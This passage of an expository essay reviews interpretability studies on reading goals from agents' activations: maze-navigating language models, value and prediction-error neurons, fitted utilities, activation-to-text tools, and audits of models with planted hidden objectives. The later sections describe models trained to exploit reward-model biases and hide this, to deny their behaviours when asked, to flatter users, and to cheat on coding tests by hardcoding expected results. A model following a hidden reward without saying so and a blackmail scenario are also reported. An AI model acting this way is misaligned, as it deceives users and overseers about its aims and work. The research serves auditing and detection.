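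The position signal also depended on an extra training objective, which rewarded the network for reporting its own location. In agents trained without this objective, the decoders did no better than chance. These agents did worse in large arenas, so the signal was probably useful there, but they moved in much the same way. Agents could therefore explore in loops and return to patches without a position signal that these decoders could detect.

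Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that neuroscience's tools are of limited use for understanding brains if they can't explain an agent whose activity and behaviour are fully accessible. The same access would allow a direct test of planning. An experimenter could take two copies of an agent at the same spot in the same arena, one about to leave for a northern patch and the other for a southern one, and swap their recurrent activity. If that activity holds the plan, each copy should head for the other's patch.

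## Probing language model agents for the goal of a task

A language model agent usually gets its goal in words. If the prompt tells it to reach the square marked G, we can read the task there without a decoder. It is less obvious what information about that goal the model's activations contain, and whether this information determines what the model does.

Two related studies examined this in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model reads a maze as a block of text with one symbol per square, writes out its reasoning, and then chooses to move up, down, left or right. After each move, it gets the updated maze and reasons from scratch.

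### Mazes with and without a useless key

Arghal and colleagues tested the model in random mazes from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some open rooms and others dense with walls. The share of moves on a shortest path fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 79% in the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 67% in the densest mazes.

They also reflected, rotated and transposed each maze, or swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. They concluded that the agent responds to the task rather than incidental features of the layout. But the original mazes were already random, so if the agent tended to go right, a reflection would help it in some mazes and hurt it in others, and the average could stay the same.

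The tests with keys reveal more. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. After Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. In a third maze, with two equally short routes, the agent took the one with the key 67% of the time.

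An observer who applied IRL to these detours would infer a reward for the key, although the prompt gives it none. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it explains how keys work and stresses that the agent needs one to open a door. Replacing the key with an object that the prompt doesn't mention would help distinguish these explanations.

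The 75% is also less striking than it sounds, because only about 3% of moves in the maze without a door were non-optimal, and a wrong move in a random direction would often lead towards the key anyway. For the maze with two routes, there is no comparison with how often the agent took the same route when there was no key on it.

### What the activations contain

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at the last three tokens (the units of text a model processes) before the reasoning began and the last three before the answer. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one square, and trained it to predict whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The probe's predictions for all the squares form a map.

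A non-linear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, while a linear one never exceeded 39%. The decoded map was imprecise. In the largest mazes, according to Arghal and colleagues' conference poster, the probe labelled the true goal square as a goal 87% of the time, but only 7% of the squares it labelled as goals were correct. It must therefore have marked about 0.87/0.07 ≈ 12 squares as the goal in each maze.

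Some of this blur comes from how the probe was trained. A 15 by 15 maze has 225 squares and only one goal, but the researchers balanced the training data so that goals were as common as any other kind of square. A probe trained this way will label far too many squares as goals. A fairer measure is the one square it rates most likely to be the goal. In the largest mazes, that square was the goal only 20% of the time, but it was less than two squares away on average.

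To test whether the agent makes mistakes because its own map of the maze is wrong, Arghal and colleagues compared its moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That figure needs a baseline, because a move that is wrong in the real maze can be right on an inaccurate decoded map by chance. In an open room, for example, moving left is correct for nearly half of all possible goal squares. Scoring the moves against decoded maps from different mazes would show how often this happens. But the model often acted on better information than the probe recovered. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real maze 87% of the time for the smallest mazes and 61% for the largest.

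Even decoding a perfect map would not reveal the goal, because the location of G is only something the model perceives, like the location of the cheese in the earlier mazes. To look for the goal, a researcher could keep the maze fixed and change the instruction, so that the model has to reach G in half the trials and another object in the rest. A probe that could tell these trials apart would still have to beat one trained on the prompt, because the prompt contains the instruction.

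### Decoding the next moves

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. They scored it by how often its first N predictions were all correct. Guessing would get one move right 25% of the time and all of the first five right 0.1% of the time.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Next five moves all correct | 7.3% | Below 7.3% |
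| Squares classified correctly on the map | 75% | 60% |
| Average error in distance to the goal | 3.2 steps | 2.7 steps |

Reasoning made the next move easier to decode but the map harder to decode. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing its surroundings broadly towards choosing an action. But the result only concerns a few tokens. A transformer can attend to any earlier part of its text, so the last tokens before the answer don't need to contain a map that is still in the prompt.

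The five-move result may not show that the agent has a plan, because the agent tends to move in straight lines when there are no walls in the way. If it continues in the same direction 65% of the time, a decoder that could read only the first move, and repeated it, would get all five moves right 0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 7.4% of the time, almost exactly the observed score.

The figures after reasoning complicate this explanation. The decoder got the first move right 66.5% of the time, so repeating that move would give about 12%, but the decoder did worse. Either the agent turns more often than I assumed, which would make the 7.3% better evidence of a plan, or the decoder failed to learn this easy rule. A baseline that repeats the decoded first move would show which is true.

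### Checking that the probe isn't solving the maze

A powerful decoder could extract a map from the activations and compute the route itself, so its success would not be evidence of the model's plans. To guard against this, Arghal and colleagues had their decoder predict all ten moves together, so it can't build a route by working from each predicted move to the next. They also compared decoders with one, two and four layers, because if the decoder were computing the route itself, a larger one should do better.

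The two-layer decoder did best overall, and after reasoning it beat the four-layer one. Even a one-layer decoder predicted the next move correctly 45.5% of the time before reasoning and 50.6% after. These results make it unlikely that the decoder was solving the mazes itself, at least when predicting the next move. They aren't conclusive, because the four-layer decoder may have done worse by overfitting, with only 3,000 runs to learn from.

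Another common check is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference is called selectivity. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for the colour of an object seemed to work in six language models. In one model, the correct colour was among the probe's ten best guesses 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the control probe. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by learning the list of colours.

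Training a probe on random labels can show whether it memorises, but not whether it computes the answer itself, since random labels have no solution to work out. Detecting that requires a baseline trained on the raw input, as in the Craftax study. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used one for language models playing simple games against an opponent whose strategy they had to infer. A linear predictor trained on the information in the prompt did almost as well as the probe when the target was the opponent's habits, which are little more than a count of past moves. It stayed near chance when the target was the game's equilibrium, which requires a more complicated calculation, so the model must have done at least part of that calculation.

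### The belief-action gap

An agent that knows where it is and which squares it prefers can still choose badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this failure in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs of GPT-OSS-20B in a single 9 by 9 maze with a key, a locked door and a goal.

Probes estimated the agent's beliefs as probabilities for its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. A one-step version of IRL estimated the value of each state as a weighted sum of the activations typical of that state. It fitted the weights so that a Boltzmann policy, comparing the four states the agent could reach next, best reproduced the model's moves. Because this method estimates beliefs from activations rather than from behaviour, as inverse rational control does, it can detect when an agent acts against its beliefs.

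The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action minus the expected value of the action the agent took:

R = max_a′ E[g(T(s,a′))] − E[g(T(s,a))]

Here g is the inferred value, T(s,a) is the state that action a leads to from state s, and E averages over the states the agent might be in, according to the probe. Suppose the probe gives an 80% probability to square X and 20% to square Y, and only two moves are worth considering:

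| Move | Value if at X (80%) | Value if at Y (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Right | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |

If the agent goes right, the gap is 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8. If it goes up, the gap is 0, even if it was at Y and should have gone right. Okcu and colleagues count that loss separately, as the value of knowing the state. An agent that knew its position would expect 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, so the knowledge is worth 4.8 − 4.2 = 0.6.

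Okcu and colleagues made the model answer straight after the prompt to get its choice before reasoning. The average gap was 0.467 for these choices and 0.268 for those made after reasoning. But the decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning. For states that the probes hadn't seen in training, the decoded position was within one square of the truth 96% of the time before reasoning and 61% after. They conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

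### What a weak value model does to the gap

That conclusion depends on the inferred values, which predict the model's behaviour poorly. On held-out states, they predicted 29% of the moves made before reasoning and 45% of those made after, compared with 25% for random guessing. The forced answers were also heavily skewed towards some directions, so always guessing the most common move might have beaten 29%.

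When the agent's position is certain, the gap is 0 if the agent takes the move the value model ranks highest and positive otherwise. A positive gap can therefore mean that the agent ignored its preferences or that the researcher got those preferences wrong. If the value model fits better after reasoning, the gap will tend to shrink, even if the agent follows its real preferences equally well before and after.

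The two averages are also on different scales, because Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values before and after reasoning. Under their Boltzmann policy, a gap of 0.467 in a known state means that the best move is exp(0.467) ≈ 1.6 times as probable as the one the agent took. For a gap of 0.268, the ratio is 1.3. These preferences are mild enough that a slightly different fit could reverse many of them.

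As a control, Okcu and colleagues trained the value model on a perfect planner's moves instead of the agent's own. In a separate four-room maze, this raised its accuracy from 45% to 96%. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank moves correctly. But if the goal stays in one place, the activations need to contain only the agent's position and nothing about the goal, because the value model can learn from the planner which positions are good.

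Researchers can avoid inferring an agent's preferences from its moves by using values defined by the task. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored each move by the agent's resulting distance from the goal, given the walls it had seen so far. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen models in 5 by 5 mazes. A linear probe identified the best move while the model preferred a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, and the reverse happened in less than 2%.

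This is stronger evidence that useful information went unused. The probe ranked moves correctly even when a wall forced a detour, where a simple distance rule fails. But Luo and colleagues compared the probe with that fixed rule, not with a probe trained on the prompt. In such a small maze, knowing which neighbouring squares are blocked and where the goal is might be enough to rank most moves.

Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap in games with known payoffs, where the best response to the decoded beliefs would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The prompt restricted the model's answer to a single letter, so the model could not write out the calculation that turns a belief about the opponent into a good move. At least some of the gap may come from difficulty with that calculation.

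### How a choice forms during reasoning

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. The probability of its eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

The model's answers about the maze rarely changed when its favourite move did. At each point, the researchers asked it six questions about the walls on each side, the key and the door. The favourite move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any of the six answers changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

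That doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored what it knew. A chess player can see every piece on the board and still change their mind about a move while working through the consequences. The six questions cover the model's immediate surroundings, so they wouldn't reveal an error further along the route. The clearest examples of a disconnect between what the model knew and what it did are three decisions in which it walked into a wall that it correctly reported was there. But the reports came from separate queries, which may have prompted the model to retrieve information it hadn't used when choosing its move.

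### Changing the text and changing the activations

To find out what controls the model's choice of move, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model mostly followed the reasoning. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move the reasoning had originally led to, depending on how much of the reasoning they included, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move the prompt had originally led to.

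Adding a single sentence to the prompt often changed the model's choice. When the sentence claimed that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if its probability for the eventual move was below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases.

Editing the activations worked much less well. The researchers edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where a probe could predict how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations in that window with those from another decision produced the other decision's move 20.8% of the time at the best layer tested.

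These failures don't show that the model doesn't use the information. The edits covered only a few tokens at one layer, so later layers could still draw on the rest of the prompt and reasoning. The probe at this location also predicted how decided the model was rather than which move it favoured, so this may have been a poor place to change the move. Finally, Okcu and colleagues had no steering direction already known to work in this model, so they couldn't check that their method was able to succeed.

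Arghal and colleagues got a similar result when they moved the agent or the goal in a maze and copied activations between the two versions. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer always changed it at some token positions, including those that describe the maze. But replacing everything the model has computed about the maze is close to giving it a different maze, so this reveals little about where the model stores the goal.

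A direction can be good for reading a quantity but bad for changing it. For example, one unit's activation might equal the value of a move plus noise, while a second unit's activation equals the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, which cancels the noise. Steering along the probe's direction would raise the first unit and lower the second, although a real change in value would affect only the first.

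Luo and colleagues therefore learned their edits from natural changes in the activations. They compared prompts in which a square was blocked with matching prompts in which it was free, and recorded how the activations changed as the values of the moves changed. Adding these differences shifted the models' preferences more consistently than adding the probe's direction did, especially in later layers. When they used the edits to guide the models in 100 new mazes, successes rose from 14 to 30 for the smaller Qwen model, from 59 to 68 for the larger one, and from 58 to 64 for GPT-OSS-20B.

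The first of these gains is substantial, but the last could be due to chance. It is also unclear what the edit changed. Because the edit was derived from blocking and unblocking squares, it may have made the model act as if a path were blocked, which would be a change in belief rather than value.

### Reading the situation instead of the action

If probes could reveal what an agent was about to do, people could use them to stop a harmful action before it happened. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Fomin, David and LeVi tested this idea in three language models and got three negative results.

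In a Qwen model, one direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original. It was useless as an alarm because it never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action. In a Llama model, probes were applied to the activations at the end of an unsafe opening that had been written for it. The probes identified the subject of the prompt almost perfectly, but the best prediction of what the model would do next was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome. Probes trained on one subject mostly failed on another.

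The third test used directions for emotions in a Gemma model that had an opportunity to blackmail someone. The directions made sense as descriptions of emotions, and steering with them had effects. But comparison with directions for unrelated subjects, such as cats and the weather, weakened the case that those effects were specific to emotion. If Fomin and colleagues had compared the emotion directions only with no steering, they might have concluded that they had found a motive.

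A quick check for this problem is to probe the network before it has done any processing. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) did this while studying failures of language model agents. Its probes were already well above chance at the first layer, because the content of the prompt was readable there. The same direction affected behaviour only much deeper in the network.

The prompt can also reveal the answer in less obvious ways. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tests whether a model represents the path it doesn't take. The model chose between two branches of a small network of states. Sion first planned to decode the state at the end of the rejected branch, but in all 300 pilot examples this was the state with the lowest reward in the prompt. Sion switched to a state in the middle of the branch and fixed the analysis in advance. The probe then got both members of a matched pair right 2%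 of the time, compared with 19.5% for a predictor that used simple features of the text and the model's choice.

Probes and steering have agreed better for a simpler kind of decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine, or answer without one. Linear probes accurately predicted this choice before the model had written any reasoning. On this evidence alone, the probes could again be detecting the situation rather than the model's decision, since the prompt lists the available tools and some requests plainly don't match them.

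The missing evidence came from steering, where adding or subtracting the average difference between the two kinds of case reversed up to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for a song and the only tool could set the volume. The model explained that it couldn't play music, but when steered, it reasoned that it should turn the volume up to 100. Steering changed whether the model used a tool, but the model was still trying to satisfy the same request.

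## Preferences and hidden objectives in trained language models

If a user asks a language model for an omelette recipe and the model adds chocolate unprompted, the cause must lie in its training, much as the song a finch tries to match comes from one it heard as a chick. In language model research, looking for such tendencies is the closest equivalent to asking what an animal is optimising for.

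### Prediction errors in a language model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, while it learned from rewards described in its prompt. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the written record of its earlier choices.

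Llama represents each token with 8,192 numbers at each of its 80 layers, and a single number often plays a part in several concepts. Suppose that two units have activations of (1, 1) when the text mentions a cow and (1, −1) when it mentions coal. The first unit can't tell the two apart. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that untangles such mixtures by learning to rewrite activations as a sum of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Here it could learn a cow feature and a coal feature, so that activations of (2, 0) would come out as both together. Training minimises:

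‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖f‖₁²

Here h is the original activations, ĥ is their reconstruction from the features, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the features' activations, and β sets how strongly training favours using few features. Training doesn't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

In the main task, Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, neither of which gave a reward, then chose left or right again for a reward. It often found the best route within 30 attempts, while a smaller version of the model did no better than chance. A simulated learner that updates its values using prediction errors predicted Llama's choices better than one that uses only immediate rewards, but it raised the probability given to a typical choice by only a percentage point or two, averaged over several thousand choices.

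One feature, a little under halfway through the network, had a correlation of 0.58 with the simulated learner's prediction errors. Its activation jumped when the experimenters changed the rewards partway through. When Demircan and colleagues set this feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned less and behaved less like the simulated learner. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation didn't have that effect, but this is a weak control, because a feature that is rarely active would also have a low correlation. A fairer control would be to remove a feature that is just as active but unrelated to reward.

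In a second task, Llama read records of other learners moving through a 5 by 5 grid and predicted their moves. Its predictions got worse when four features that resembled prediction errors were set to zero. But these were the learners' prediction errors, and Llama could track them without wanting to reach anything itself, just as people can work out a gambler's preferences without sharing them.

In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk around a network of named points, and some of its features correlated with errors in its expectations about where the walk would go. Error-like features are therefore good evidence of how Llama learns from its prompt, but finding one doesn't mean that the model wants something.

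### How far the likeness to dopamine goes

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for value as well as prediction errors. They defined value as the probability that the model's finished answer will be correct, given the question and what the model has written so far. They trained a small non-linear probe to predict this from a layer's activations, then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the least important. The probe did about as well with less than 1% of its inputs, which they call "value neurons".

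Before the model has written anything, one can compare these neurons' scores for a question it will get right and one it will get wrong. The question it would get right scored higher 67% of the time, averaged across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Question length alone gave 62%, so a good part of the signal may be the visible difficulty of the question.

In a causal test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero, one layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, whereas zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6%. In the one layer where they also tested recall of facts, recall accuracy hardly changed. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they chose may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Answering a maths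 problem also takes many more steps than recalling a fact, so the same damage has more chances to cause an error. These neurons may be necessary for a task without representing its value, just as *Donkey Kong* stopped working when certain transistors were disabled.

To calculate prediction errors, Xu and colleagues divided answers into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer many times from each break. If 3 out of 10 attempts starting before a paragraph succeed, and 8 out of 10 starting after it do, the prediction error for that paragraph is +0.5, ignoring discounting. A probe could again predict these errors from a small share of the activations, which they call "dopamine neurons". They then had the model write four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy on maths problems across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they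 picked a version at random.

The similarity to dopamine is mostly in the formula. In a finch, dopamine changes how the bird sings later, but the Qwen model's weights don't change while it answers. The search also used the probe from outside the model, so the search doesn't test whether the model itself uses the signal. The feature in Llama is closer to dopamine in this respect, because removing it impaired learning within the prompt.

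It is also unclear whether these neurons represent value for the model, because the researchers chose to treat a correct answer as the reward. They could test this by telling the model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the neurons represent what the model is pursuing, their signal should rise as the answer goes wrong. If the signal still rises with correctness, it only predicts whether the maths will be right.

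### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

A more direct approach is to ask the model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each model had to choose between the two by answering "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent.

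They then fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number for how much the model prefers it. Because answers vary, each utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot's utility has a mean of 1, the property right's has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time. Like the Boltzmann policy in IRL, the formula turns utilities into choice probabilities, and the result is also a behavioural objective.

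Larger models had more consistent preferences. An inconsistent model may prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but for the largest models the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow, and they report some alarming values, including a preference for AIs over humans in some models.

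The model's choices are consistent, but that doesn't show that the utilities are its goals. Someone who ranks films by what critics would say can be consistent without revealing their own taste. A model might likewise consistently give the answers that a certain kind of assistant would give.

Mazeika and colleagues also report that models represent these utilities internally. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted utilities to two models' choices between tasks, such as maths, coding and fiction, then trained a linear probe to predict them from the activations at the end of each task's prompt. It tested whether the probe predicted choices in new contexts, whether the probe's output changed when the model's evaluation of a task changed, and whether steering along the probe's direction changed the model's choices. It also compared the probe with a baseline that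 used only the task's text. The study concludes that the probe detects an evaluation of the task, not just a description of it.

When the model took on an evil persona, the sign of the probe's response flipped. We would expect this if the probe measures how the model evaluates things, but the flip also suggests that the preferences belong to whichever character the model is playing. If so, the model may not have a single set of utilities to decode.

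### Do the preferences survive a change of wording?

A common objection is that a model's stated values depend on how someone asks. *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a 2025 review, found that they depend heavily on context and method, and adds that this undermines the assumption, standard for people, that values are stable across situations. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), answers to value questionnaires have shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the format of the answers.

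The utilities in Mazeika and colleagues' study hold up better than that. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* notes that they stayed coherent when the questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased, given new option labels or preceded by unrelated text. It challenges them on other grounds, describing a model's preferences as reshaped by the setting in which it is deployed. Sensitivity to setting is a more serious problem than sensitivity to wording, because a model that works as a coding assistant may never be given a bare choice between "A" and "B".

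Stated preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that found substantial differences between the preferences models state and those their choices reveal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested this with pairs of prompts that set the same task and differed only in whether success would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other language models then compared the work without knowing which prompt had produced it.

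If the rankings were goals, the model should have done better work for the outcomes it preferred, as a thirsty rat works harder for water. The study instead reports a gap between the model's utilities and its behaviour. Comparing the quality of the model's work is a better test for a goal than asking it more questions, but this test could miss a goal. A rat gives up time and energy to press a lever, whereas a model may do its best whether or not it prefers the outcome, because it gives up nothing by trying harder.

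### Turning activations into text

A probe can find only what its labels describe, so researchers have to guess the goal first. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends the training to more kinds of task so that the model can handle new kinds of questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the training data and proposes fixes, such as giving the oracle activations from several layers and token positions at once.

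An oracle's answers depend on how the question is worded. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that simple rewordings moved its oracles' scores by as much as 10% either way. A leading question also gives an oracle material for a plausible story.

Their own tool asks no question. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, which they score as:

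1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained versions score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the texts preserve much of what is in the activations. A text can score well without being true or even readable. To keep the texts readable, the researchers first train the two copies on summaries of ordinary text.

The texts often contain false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records referred to a source that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about what the model had read. Decoding goals depends on claims about what the model is trying to do, which are harder to check.

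Causal tests help with some of these problems. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, for a random odd number, but the instructions before the request included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. However, the reward did appear in the text produced by a tool that translates the model's activations into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random edit of the same kind.

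The edit changed what the model treated as rewarded, and its choice changed to match. This is fairly good evidence that the model was choosing numbers for the reward in this setting, though the researchers warn that its behaviour on this prompt is brittle. Another test gave less clear results: the tool's text suggested that the model was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", but editing the text to say "mouse" changed the rhyme only about half the time.

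Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a simpler tool, a "lens" that uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to understand networks completely to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading model outputs. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates real incidents in which models misbehaved, and the explanation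 often depends on what was happening inside the model at the time.

### A model with a planted objective

Researchers can test these tools on a model whose objective they planted. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its objective was to do whatever a *reward model* would score highly. A reward model is a network that scores answers during training in place of human raters, and it can have biases that the model being trained could exploit.

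They planted the objective in two stages. They first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. For example, reward models supposedly favor recipes with chocolate and penalize advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why. The other five serve as a test, because a model that also acts on them has learned something more general than 47 separate habits.

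Human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. This is limited evidence that goals can be read from activations, because interpretability tools had helped in earlier audits by leading the auditor back to the training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

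In later work with AI agents as auditors, success depended on the sparse autoencoder's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a study that preceded their own, in which agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained on data that left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have worked as an elaborate way to search those documents.

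In the study's own audits, agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training often searched for a term like "reward model" and found the invented paper almost at once. Agents that could also search the data from the second stage did worse, because they spent most of their effort on that data. Finding the paper through a quick search did not require access to activations.

Without access to the training data, agents that could talk to the model and use other interpretability tools found the objective less than 3% of the time. Anthropic reports that adding the activation-to-text tool raised this to 12–15%. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then applied the tool and found text describing this as a known bias of reward models. The tool helped agents connect odd behaviours to a common cause, but it didn't help them find many more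 of these behaviours.

So the internal evidence revealed information that behaviour alone rarely did, although at least 85% of these audits still failed. Some of this information may not have come from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the tool from copies of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents, so the tool might mention the Oxford paper because of that training. Running the same tool on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to rule this out. If the tool relies on the activations, it should then not mention reward models' biases.

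The scoring also does not separate a model's information from its motives. An audit counted as a success if it established that the model had information about these biases as a documented phenomenon. A model could have that information and still add chocolate out of habit. To show that the belief drives the behaviour, an experimenter could edit the activations to represent reward models as disliking chocolate and see whether the model stops adding it to recipes.

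### Fifty-six models

Testing tools on a single planted objective can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered the user, for example, and others favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours when asked.

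An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it ended each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
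| Completing answers that someone else has begun, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the text the model produces. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, these tools made little difference or lowered the success rate. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest.

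Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, tools that read activations exposed the behaviour far more often than ordinary chat did. Chat exposed it in 1 of 16 audits, a sparse autoencoder in 8, and an activation oracle in 14. Two of the text-based tools each exposed it in 15, so the behaviour could also be found without reading activations.

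Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Some failures were therefore due to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a fairly small model. A better investigator might learn more from the same activations.

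Many of the 14 behaviours, such as getting peppier as a conversation goes on, are also closer to habits than goals. Even the model that favours Russia may just have learned to phrase things in a certain way. An auditor could test this with a policy question where the answer that sounds friendliest to Russia would damage its interests. The model should still give that answer if it has only learned a way of phrasing things, but not if it is pursuing Russia's interests.
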